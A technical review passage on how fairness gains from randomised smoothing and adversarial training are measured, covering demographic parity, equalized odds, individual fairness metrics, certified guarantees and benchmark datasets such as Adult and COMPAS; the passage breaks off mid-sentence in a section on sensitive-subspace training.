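# Fairness gains from smoothing and adversarial training: what they cost in accuracy and how to measure it

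## The claim, the fairness measures and the datasets

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants into those worth interviewing and those not. When the cases are people, a classifier can favour one protected group over another. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, by which an auditor checks for unequal treatment. Algorithmic fairness is the field that measures such differences in treatment and tries to reduce them. Some of its methods come from research on adversarial robustness, which studies how to keep a model's output steady when someone makes a small change to the input in order to alter the output. Randomised smoothing averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input. Adversarial training fits the model to inputs that an algorithm has perturbed, within a limit, to raise the model's error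 as much as possible. Either method should yield a model whose output changes little when the input changes little, and several research groups have reported that such models are also fairer, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, smoothed neural networks on four datasets and reported fairness guarantees "at little cost to utility". Their guarantee limits how differently the model can treat two similar people, and they did not measure any gap between groups. Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, combined retraining on adversarial examples with a second technique. They reported smaller gaps between groups and better predictions, but offered no guarantee for similar people.

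Even after the fairness gap has been chosen, the result can depend on the test data. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a small neural network on Adult, a US census dataset, both adversarially and by ordinary training, which minimises average loss on unperturbed data. They tested both versions on clean data (the original records) and attacked data (the same records after an adversarial perturbation). On attacked data, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 24.2 percentage points after ordinary training and 18.9 after adversarial training, and adversarial training scored 11.5 points higher on balanced accuracy. On clean data, the gap was 18.6 points after ordinary training and 18.3 after adversarial training, and adversarial training scored 0.7 points lower on balanced accuracy. A reader who saw only the attacked figures would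 conclude that adversarial training improved both fairness and accuracy, although it had almost no effect on either on clean data.

The 0.3-point difference on clean data is also small compared with the variation between repeats. Rivas and Frank repeated everything three times, each time with a new split of the data into training and test parts and a new seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run). The gap after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across these repeats.

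The choice of baseline also matters. Ordinary training makes no attempt at fairness, so its fairness gap is easy to improve on. Rivas and Frank say they did not show that their fairness-constrained adversarial training is better than ordinary training with the same kind of constraint. Yeom and Fredrikson compared their smoothed networks mainly with logistic regression, a simple linear model. On three of their four datasets, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5% of logistic regression's, so the network had little advantage to lose. To check a claim that a method improves fairness with little loss of accuracy, a reader needs to know which gap narrowed, on which data, against which baseline and with what uncertainty.

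### Accuracy and the gaps between groups

We can compute all the group measures from one invented example. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and a classifier decides whom to shortlist.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Qualified, rejected | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 48 | 72 | 120 |
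| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (44 + 120) / 200, or 82%. Because 140 of the 200 people are unqualified, a classifier that rejected everybody would score 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. The classifier gets 44 of 60 qualified people right (73.3%) and 120 of 140 unqualified people right (85.7%), so its balanced accuracy is 79.5%, compared with 50% for rejecting everybody.

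The demographic-parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The classifier shortlists 44% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap is 24 points. Some authors, such as Rivas and Frank, keep the sign, and others report the absolute value. Others report the ratio of the two rates, here 20/44 or 0.45, because US employment regulators use 0.8 as a threshold for disparate impact, as Delobelle and colleagues note.

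Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave two objections to demographic parity. A firm could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it chose the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction wherever the groups differ in their share of positive cases. In the example, a flawless classifier would shortlist 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, a demographic-parity gap of 20 points.

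Their alternatives, equal opportunity and equalized odds, compare people who have the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, and the equal-opportunity gap is the difference between those rates. The classifier shortlists 32 of 40 qualified people in group A (80%) and 12 of 20 in group B (60%), a gap of 20 points. Group B has only 20 qualified people, so one changed decision about them moves the gap by 5 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates. Those are 12/60 (20%) in group A and 8/80 (10%) in group B, which adds a second gap of 10 points. Papers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, which gives 0.30 here. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues,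 2026) takes half the sum, which gives 0.15 for the same decisions.

How do the measures relate? Rivas and Frank split the demographic-parity gap into parts. Write $\pi$ for a group's share of truly positive cases, TPR for its true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate. Then the gap equals

$$\pi_A(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B) + (1-\pi_A)(\mathrm{FPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_B) + (\pi_A-\pi_B)(\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_B).$$

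With the numbers above, this is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 8 + 6 + 10 = 24 points. The final 10 points come from the groups' different shares of qualified people, and they would remain if the classifier treated group A's qualified and unqualified applicants as it now treats group B's. The parts can also offset one another. Rivas and Frank prove that a classifier with no demographic-parity gap can have an equal-opportunity gap of any size, in either direction. An improvement in one of these measures therefore doesn't show whether the other has improved.

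A gap also does not show who gained. The 20-point equal-opportunity gap in the example could be closed in two simple ways. If the classifier shortlisted four more qualified people from group B, both true-positive rates would be 80% and accuracy would rise to 84%. If it rejected eight more qualified people from group A, both rates would be 60%, accuracy would fall to 78%, and nobody in group B would be better off. Researchers call this second outcome levelling down, and it can be detected only by looking at each group's rate.

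### Individual fairness

Everything so far needs only counts of labels, predictions and group membership. Individual fairness needs more. It is the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions, and it comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They assume a similarity metric $d$, a distance that says which people count as similar for the task in hand. The classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for every pair of people $x$ and $y$ it must satisfy

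$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output may change no faster than the input. With a yes-or-no decision and the usual choice of $D$ (statistical distance), the left-hand side is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If the metric puts two applicants 0.05 apart, their chances of being on the shortlist may differ by at most 5 points. A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always passes, so the condition means little without a measure of accuracy beside it.

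Dwork and colleagues counted justifying the availability of the metric among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator. A guarantee of individual fairness is only as good as its metric. If the metric treats a feature that stands in for race as highly relevant, the guarantee permits large differences in treatment between people who differ in that feature.

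A model that is fair to individuals is not necessarily fair to groups. Dwork and colleagues showed that their condition for individual fairness implies equal rates of positive predictions only when the two groups lie close together under the metric. When the groups lie far apart, equal rates may require a different cut-off for each group, and then two nearly identical people in different groups can get different predictions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues review the methods that try to balance individual and group fairness.

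*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes individual fairness as stability when a person's features shift a little, and demographic parity as stability when the mix of groups shifts. In the hiring example, the classifier would shortlist 44% of a pool made up entirely of group A and 20% of a pool made up entirely of group B, and this 24-point difference is the demographic-parity gap. Smoothing and adversarial training perturb features but not the mix of groups, so they bear directly on individual fairness, while any effect on a group gap needs a further explanation.

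### How smoothing and adversarial training work

Randomised smoothing is applied to an existing model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to an input many times, run the model on every noisy copy and return the most frequent answer. The fairness version of Yeom and Fredrikson returns the frequencies themselves. If 70,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an applicant's record get a yes, the output is 0.70. Two applicants with nearly the same record have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so their outputs are close even if the original model put one just above its cut-off and the other just below. The main setting is the width of the noise. More noise makes the output steadier but also hides differences that matter for the prediction, and with unlimited noise every applicant would get the same score. Sampling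 also adds computation, since Yeom and Fredrikson ran the model 100,000 times for each prediction, as in this example.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss $\ell$, a penalty for wrong predictions, small on average. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside that one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

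For each training example, the algorithm looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. It then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed example, and repeats. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the result back within the limit whenever it goes past. Rivas and Frank took ten steps, changed only six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, and held categorical fields such as occupation fixed. Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a model that survives a PGD search may still fail against a stronger attack, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

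In this reference, adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs. It is easily confused with adversarial debiasing, which targets a gap between groups directly and does not perturb inputs. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes adversarial debiasing as training a second model to predict a person's group from the main model's output, while training the main model to make that prediction fail.

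Some papers combine two kinds of adversarial training. In Delobelle and colleagues' system, one component generates slightly altered records that the model misclassifies and adds them to the training data with their original labels. Another is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal representation. A fairness gain from the combined system could come from either component, so that gain alone is weak evidence that training on perturbed inputs improves fairness.

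### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few tabular datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, searched 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still uses all three, alongside a medical survey. According to *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets.

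The Adult dataset comes from the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) data repository lists 48,842 people, of whom 45,222 have complete records. Among those with complete records, 24.78% earn more than $50,000, so always predicting the lower income is right 75.22% of the time.

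The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk-assessment tool that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data to audit the tool for racial bias. It covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. The label is whether police arrested the person again within two years. Le Quy and colleagues report 7,214 records, or 6,172 after cleaning, with 1.2 negative cases for each positive one, so the majority class makes up about 55%.

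German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The label is whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. 700 did, so a model that approves everybody is 70% accurate. Researchers usually audit by age and sometimes by sex, although the data do not record sex reliably. Test sets are often a fifth of the dataset, which here is 200 people, the same number as in the hiring example.

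In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built replacements from the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. They defined five tasks, each with age, race and sex among its features, and released versions for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The ACS dataset sizes in the table are for the whole country in 2018.

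| Dataset | Records | Positive label | Accuracy of always predicting the majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | 75.2% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | New arrest within two years | about 55% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Paid every instalment on time | 70.0% |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | 63.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1,138,289 | Has public health insurance | 70.2% |
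| ACSMobility | 620,937 | Same address a year earlier | 73.6% |
| ACSEmployment | 3,236,107 | Employed | 56.7% |
| ACSTravelTime | 1,466,648 | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% |

The last column matters for any claim that a method loses little accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts the majority class has no gap on any of the group measures and satisfies individual fairness under every metric. The accuracy a method can lose should therefore be judged against the difference between a useful model and that constant one. On Adult, logistic regression reaches 85%, as Ding and colleagues report, about ten points above the constant classifier. Losing two points there removes a fifth of what the model had learned, as measured by accuracy. On ACSMobility, logistic regression reaches 73.7%, only a tenth of a point above the constant classifier, so a method could reduce the model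 to constant predictions and a paper could still truthfully report a negligible drop in accuracy.

Papers that use the same dataset can also differ in the records and features they keep. Rivas and Frank use all 45,222 complete Adult records and 13 fields, leaving out sex. Yeom and Fredrikson use only the five numerical features. Delobelle and colleagues use about 32,000 records, close to the size of the original training file, and nine features. On COMPAS they keep only defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, which leaves 5,278 people. An accuracy from one of these papers is therefore not a baseline for another, and a loss of accuracy is meaningful only when the same authors ran both models on the same version of the data.

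## Randomised smoothing: what it guarantees and what it costs

Individual fairness needs a similarity metric, and a good one is hard to write down. Yeom and Fredrikson argue that it may be easier to judge whether a given metric is reasonable, so they start from a trained model and ask which metric it already satisfies. In a linear regression, if one extra unit of a feature moves the prediction by 0.3, the tightest metric gives that feature a weight of 0.3, and a reviewer can discuss whether that is too much. A neural network has no such short summary, so for networks they choose a metric first and use smoothing to make the network satisfy it.

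### From a metric to an amount of noise

The metric gives every feature $i$ a weight $w_i$. In the version that goes with Gaussian noise, the distance between two people is

$$D(x,x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

A feature's weight $w_i$ sets how large a difference in treatment a difference in that feature justifies, and a weight of zero justifies none. The smoothed model adds independent Gaussian noise to each feature, with variance $1/(2\pi w_i)$, runs the original network on the noisy record and outputs the probability of a yes. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that, for any original yes-or-no model, two people's probabilities then differ by at most $D(x,x')$. Features with smaller weights get wider noise, so a feature with almost no weight has almost no influence on the output.

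The proof bounds the worst case. Take two people, $x$ and $x'$, and suppose that the smoothed probability of a yes at $x$ is 0.4. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from hypothesis testing, the original model that gives 0.4 at $x$ and the highest probability at $x'$ is the one that returns a yes wherever the noise around $x'$ is dense enough compared with the noise around $x$. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, those points lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the problem reduces to one dimension. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ slides a bell curve past a fixed cut-off, and the probability of a yes changes by the area under the part of the curve that crosses it. That area is at most the length of the slide times the height of the curve's peak. In standard deviations, the length is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,D(x,x')$ and the height is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the probability changes by at most $D(x,x')$.

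This guarantee is equally strong for everyone, whereas the certificate of Cohen and colleagues gives each input its own radius within which the prediction cannot change. Yeom and Fredrikson also prove that no smaller metric of the same kind would hold for every possible model, so the noise is no wider than the worst case requires, though a particular network may need less.

Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the method estimates it from $n$ noisy copies. With $m$ possible answers, the chance that a pair of people exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2m\,e^{-4n\epsilon^2/m^2}$. For a yes-or-no decision and a margin of one percentage point, the bound is 0.00018 with 100,000 copies, or about one pair in 5,500. With 10,000 copies it is 1.47, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound applies to each pair separately, and a test set of 200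 people contains 19,900 pairs, so even with 100,000 copies, three or four pairs on average could exceed the limit by more than a point. Sampling also makes any measured fairness gap a little noisier.

Adding noise to records of people produces some impossible copies, such as a person with a negative age. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding copies can void the guarantee. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of the copies and 90% of the rest get a yes. The reported probability is 0.90, but the probability that a copy both survives and gets a yes is only 0.09, and the usual proof applies to the 0.09. The guarantee holds if the retained set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Limiting each feature to a permitted range gives a convex set, so dropping negative ages is safe. Keeping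 only the copies on which the model is confident can break the guarantee, and Khilji and colleagues found decisions that changed inside a supposedly certified radius when a published method did this.

### What a cut-off does to the guarantee

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature $x$ and shortlists every applicant with $x \ge 0$, and the metric's weight is 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Smoothing turns the classifier's step into an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope, at the old cut-off, is 1.

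| Applicant's $x$ | Original decision | Smoothed probability of a yes | Decision after a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | Reject | 0.105 | Reject |
| −0.01 | Reject | 0.490 | Reject |
| 0.01 | Shortlist | 0.510 | Shortlist |
| 0.50 | Shortlist | 0.895 | Shortlist |

The two applicants in the middle are 0.02 apart. The original classifier gives them opposite results, while the smoothed one gives them probabilities 0.02 apart, as the guarantee requires. But most employers want a decision, and the obvious way to get one is to shortlist everyone whose probability is at least 0.5. That restores the original decision for every applicant, so accuracy is unchanged, but the two middle applicants again get opposite results. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that thresholding is incompatible with individual fairness, because a cut-off can turn an arbitrarily small difference in probability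 into a yes for one person and a no for another.

An employer who wants to keep the guarantee has to act on the probability itself, for instance by holding a lottery in which the applicant at 0.01 has a 51% chance. The loss of accuracy should then be measured using mean confidence, the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is also the lottery's expected accuracy. Suppose that applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and that the qualified ones are exactly those with $x \ge 0$. The smoothed model is right 100% of the time with the cut-off, while the lottery is right 84% of the time, so keeping the guarantee lowers accuracy by 16 points in this example. A paper that reports the accuracy of a smoothed model with the cut-off measures the loss only for users who give up individual fairness.

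Cohen and colleagues' radius partly solves this problem because it applies to decisions made with a cut-off. In this example the radius equals the distance to the cut-off, so it is 0.5 for the applicant at 0.5 and 0.01 for the applicant at 0.01. The guarantee is therefore useful to people far from the cut-off but almost useless to those close to it.

### The four-dataset experiment

Yeom and Fredrikson tested the method on the Adult, COMPAS, Strategic Subject List and Seizure datasets. The Strategic Subject List holds scores from a Chicago Police Department model that rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and the task was to predict the score from the same eight features. Each Seizure record holds 178 readings from one second of an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of brain activity), and the task was to detect a seizure. On each dataset they trained a network with two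 hidden layers of 128 units, smoothed it, and measured accuracy and mean confidence.

The clearest result is on the Seizure dataset, where logistic regression reached 82.2% accuracy and the unsmoothed network 96.6%. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed network stayed within 0.2 points of the unsmoothed one under two of the three metrics tested, keeping almost all of its 14-point advantage over logistic regression. This is good evidence that smoothing need not reduce a network's accuracy to that of a linear model, but weak evidence about fairness, because the "similar people" here are similar recordings and the task involves no protected group.

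The number of features may also help to explain why accuracy fell so little. Yeom and Fredrikson scaled their weights to average 1 on every dataset, and the same average weight gives a weaker guarantee when there are more features. If all 178 weights were 1, two recordings that differed by 0.075 on every reading would be a distance of 1 apart, and at that distance the guarantee allows the probability of a yes to be 1 for one recording and 0 for the other. With the five features they used from Adult, two people would have to differ by 0.45 on every feature to be that far apart.

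On the other three datasets, the Gaussian-smoothed networks roughly matched or beat logistic regression. Most of these results appear only in a chart, and the text doesn't report how much they vary across seeds or splits. The unsmoothed network was already close to logistic regression on these datasets, and differences that small are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Laplace noise, which comes with a similar guarantee, did worse than Gaussian noise. Its heavier tails make more of the noisy copies very unlike the person.

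These experiments also trained the networks on noisy data, because earlier work had found that this helps the smoothed model. Smoothing can therefore involve changing how a network is trained, as well as adding a wrapper to it. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that smoothing was ineffective without such training. They also proved that, beyond a certain noise level, a model trained with noise can no longer fit some labellings of the training data that it could fit without noise, which is one reason why accuracy falls. Later work has tried to avoid this loss. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a direct calculation and do without noisy training. On two image benchmarks, they report stronger certificates than ordinary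 smoothing, with nearly ten times less computation per input.

### What the weights can express

Yeom and Fredrikson took the weights in this experiment from a logistic regression they trained on the same data. The metric therefore lets the network respond strongly to the features that are useful to a linear model and weakly to the rest. A network that behaves much like a linear model will lose little accuracy under such a metric, so the small loss comes partly from the choice of metric. A stricter metric would lower accuracy more. If a regulator cut the weight in the one-feature example from 1 to 0.01, the noise would have a standard deviation of 4 and the lottery would be right only 55% of the time.

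If a weighted metric gives race a weight of zero, two people who differ only in race are at distance zero and must get the same probability. But weights taken from a predictive model measure how well each feature predicts the label, so neighbourhood gets a large weight if it predicts arrest, even if it is also a proxy for race.

The metric is also restrictive because it gives each feature one weight for everybody and treats the features separately. Suppose an entrance test understates one group's ability by 50 points. A fair metric would treat a score of 550 in that group as equivalent to 600 in the other, but a weighted metric would place the two people 50 points apart. It also cannot give a gap in employment less weight when the applicant was caring for a child. An expert could build such adjustments into the features before smoothing, but would then have to justify the adjusted features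 as well as the weights.

### Smoothing a representation

A weighted metric on the inputs is of little use for photographs, because the inputs are pixels and no pixel records a person's skin tone. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity with a generative model, a network that can convert a photo into a list of numbers and back. They average the lists for faces labelled as pale and for the other faces, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Moving a face's list along that direction makes the face paler or darker. Two photos count as similar if a limited move turns one into the other.

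LASSI, a method by Peychev and colleagues, uses a form of adversarial training to teach a second network to give similar photos nearly the same representation. Smoothing this network gives an upper limit on how far apart the representations of similar photos can be. Smoothing the classifier that uses those representations gives a radius within which its answer cannot change. If the limit is smaller than the radius, all the similar photos get the same answer, with high probability. This guarantee applies to the decision itself, so a cut-off does not void it. It covers only the people for whom the limit is smaller than the radius, and their share is called certified fairness.

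The table compares LASSI with the same kind of network trained without the fairness term. The first three rows use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and the last two use FairFace, a collection balanced by race.

| Task | Attributes that may vary | Baseline: accuracy / certified | LASSI: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Skin tone | 86.3% / 0.6% | 85.9% / 98.0% |
| Smiling | Skin tone, age, hair colour | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 86.5% |
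| Earrings | Skin tone | 81.3% / 24.3% | 85.0% / 98.5% |
| Age, three bands | Race | 67.0% / 0.0% | 65.1% / 90.8% |
| Age, nine bands | Race | 42.2% / 0.0% | 41.5% / 65.9% |

The accuracy losses are small, but they were measured on small test sets. Peychev and colleagues used 312 photos from CelebA because each check takes up to six seconds. Each photo is worth 0.32 points, so the 0.4-point loss in the first row is roughly one photo. The CelebA figures are averages over five seeds, which captures the variation between training runs but not the variation from the choice of test photos. On the earrings task, always giving the more common answer scores 78.2%, only about three points below the baseline. LASSI's higher accuracy suggests that the baseline was overfitting.

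The large gains in certified fairness also depend on the baseline and on the definition of similarity. A low certified share means only that the check could not rule out that the model treats similar people differently. When Peychev and colleagues calculated the skin-tone direction in another way, the baseline's share on the smiling task rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. A simpler method, which adds generated similar photos to the training data, went from 12.2% to 90.3%, while LASSI reached 98.8%. LASSI's lead over that method was 86 points with the first definition of skin tone and 8.5 with the second. Peychev and colleagues also warn that the certificate covers the faces the generative model can produce, and may not carry over to all the real people an observer would call similar.

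Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, instead used noise to limit a group measure, the demographic-parity gap. They consider an organisation that shares data with others and cannot foresee how they will use it. The organisation releases a representation of each person and wants to limit the gap of any classifier built on it. If the best possible predictor of a person's group from the representation has a balanced accuracy of $b$, no classifier on the representation can have a gap larger than $2b-1$. When nobody can guess the group better than chance, $b$ is 0.5 and the largest possible gap is zero.

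The organisation must estimate this limit from a finite sample, and a network that it trains to guess the group may miss a pattern that a later user finds. On a dataset of synthetic images of shapes, a standard method of this kind estimated the largest gap at 0.02, but a later user's network reached 0.54. Gitiaux and Rangwala added Gaussian noise to the representation, which blurs the fine patterns that a finite sample cannot reveal. The estimate rose to 0.14 and the later user's gap fell to 0.20, so the later user still exceeded the estimate, but by 0.06 instead of 0.52. These figures are medians of 100 simulations.

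The error of the estimate provably shrinks as the sample grows, but the bound is informative only when the noise is large. With 10,000 people in each group, it limits the error to 0.07 if the noise is as large as the largest representation. If the noise is a third of that size, the limit is 3.6, which is uninformative because a gap can never exceed 1. Large noise can also remove information about the original data. On a second synthetic dataset, the noisy representation had a reconstruction error of 1.19, against 0.09 or less for its rivals. On Adult, the noise did not clearly worsen the trade-off between accuracy and the gap, which was better than that of two rival methods at one end of the range and worse at the other.

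In this method, a penalty in the training objective reduces the gap, as Gitiaux and Rangwala make clear. The noise only makes the measurement of the gap more trustworthy.

### Smoothing the parameters

*Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the model's parameters rather than to the person's record. Its method, FairSmooth, trains one classifier per group on that group's data, with a penalty that pulls the classifiers' parameters towards each other. It then averages the parameters into a single classifier for everyone, and averages that classifier's output over 100,000 random draws of the parameter noise. By an argument similar to the one for inputs, two smoothed classifiers whose parameters are a distance $d$ apart give outputs that differ by at most $d/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ for any person, where $\sigma$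 is the standard deviation of the noise. For two groups, the shared classifier is halfway between the two group classifiers, so its output differs from each of theirs by at most half that amount. The certificate was 0.0147 on Adult and 0.0114 on COMPAS.

Those small certificate values limit how far the shared classifier departs from each group's own classifier. They do not limit the demographic-parity gap, because the two group classifiers may give positive predictions to very different shares of their groups. Even an unfair model can have a perfect certificate, because a penalty strong enough to make the two classifiers identical makes both $d$ and the certificate zero, whatever the gap.

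Jin and colleagues show the difference by running the method with each of its two components alone. On COMPAS, the protected attribute was race.

| Variant | Adult, by sex: accuracy | Adult: demographic-parity gap | COMPAS, by race: accuracy | COMPAS: demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

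Smoothing alone left a gap of 20 points on Adult, so the fairness gain needed the penalty as well. The combination did far better than either part, but the main tables give no spread over seeds or splits and no results for ordinary training. The comparison with other methods is also weaker than it looks, because the average accuracy improvement of 18.7% that Jin and colleagues report includes two rivals that scored 0.44 and 0.50 on Adult, where always predicting the lower income scores 0.75. Of the better rivals, one matched FairSmooth's accuracy of 0.84 with a gap of 0.13, and another matched its gap of 0.05 with an accuracy of 0.81.

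### Shrinking decision regions

In the one-feature example, smoothing followed by a cut-off left every decision unchanged. The same is true of any classifier with a single flat boundary, such as a linear model. It fails when the accepted region is surrounded by rejected ones. Suppose the classifier shortlists applicants with $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.40. Even for an applicant in the middle of the band, only 47% of the noisy copies fall inside it, so with a cut-off of 50% the smoothed classifier rejects everyone. If the band held 2% of all applicants, all of them qualified and most of them from one small group, overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, but that group would lose every place it had on the shortlist.

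Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that any such bounded region shrinks once the noise is large enough, and eventually vanishes. With more features, it vanishes at a lower noise level. A ball of radius 1 disappears at a noise level of 0.65 with 3 features and at 0.14 with 50.

They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, with networks trained on noisy images. At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.12$, accuracy was 67.8% in the worst category and 93.4% in the best. At $\sigma = 1.00$ it was 20.8% and 72.8%, so the gap doubled from about 26 points to 52. The standard deviations across repeated runs were below 2 points, so this is one of the few findings about smoothing that clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Cats were among the least accurate categories at both noise levels, and their accuracy fell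 from 67% to 22%.

Noisy training offsets part of the shrinkage because it enlarges the regions of compact categories. Without it, smoothing at $\sigma = 0.12$ took accuracy on the worst category from 78% to 0% and on the best to 100%. With it, a few compact categories start to dominate the others at high noise levels. Mohapatra and colleagues tried training on several noisy copies of each image instead of one. At $\sigma = 0.12$, accuracy on the worst category rose from 67% with one copy to 76% with 10 and 78% with 25, but was only 68% with 50. At $\sigma = 1.00$, no setting raised it above 28%.

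A difference between image classes such as cats and ships harms nobody, and the result does not transfer directly to protected groups. Decisions about people have two classes, yes and no. If smoothing shrinks the region that gets a yes, both groups receive fewer positive predictions, and the demographic-parity gap may narrow for that reason alone. In the hiring example of the previous section, halving the shortlist in both groups would cut the gap from 24 points to 12 without helping any applicant. Yeom and Fredrikson report utility averaged over everybody, so their results cannot show whether this happened on Adult or COMPAS.

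Recent work tries to protect the worst-served category during training. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the confusion matrix, a table of how often a model mistakes each category for each other one. They prove that its largest eigenvalue, which summarises how large and concentrated the mistakes are, helps to bound the error on the worst category, and they fine-tune the model with a penalty on that eigenvalue. They measure certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius above a chosen distance. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.12$ and a distance of 0.12, certified accuracy rose from 38% to 46% on the worst category and from 71.4% to 71.8% over all categories.

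The test used 50 images per category, so the eight-point gain amounts to four images, and the best competing method, at 44%, was one image behind. A share near 40% measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points. At that distance, the worst category improved by 4 to 12 points in all six combinations of noise level and starting model, although all six used the same 500 test images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 categories, the worst category rose from 26% to 32% before any perturbation. The researchers chose that category from the starting model's results and followed only that one, so another category may have been the worst after fine-tuning. They tested the penalty only on image categories, and its effect on gaps between protected groups remains unmeasured.

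## Adversarial training along directions tied to protected attributes

Gaussian noise changes a person's record in every direction at once, whereas an auditor who suspects discrimination changes one thing. In a correspondence study, the auditor takes résumés, replaces names common among white applicants with names more common among African-American applicants, and checks whether the outcomes change. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) builds a training method, SenSR, around this kind of audit. SenSR moves each training example to a comparable record on which the model does worse, then trains the model on the moved record. This is adversarial training with a different limit on the perturbation, which may be large along directions tied to a protected attribute but must otherwise be small.

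### Sensitive directions and the search for a worse case

A sensitive direction is a way of changing a record that should not change the decision. An expert can name such directions, or an algorithm can find them in data. For the Adult dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues used three: recorded sex, recorded race, and a direction defined by the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts sex from the other features. Moving a record along this third direction changes several proxies for sex together, making the record more typical of women or of men. For a text task, they represented each of 11,000 popular baby names from New York City as a list of 300 numbers and kept the 50 directions along which the names vary most. They did not need to know which race or sex any name suggests.

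The similarity metric discards the part of a difference that lies along the sensitive directions and measures what remains:

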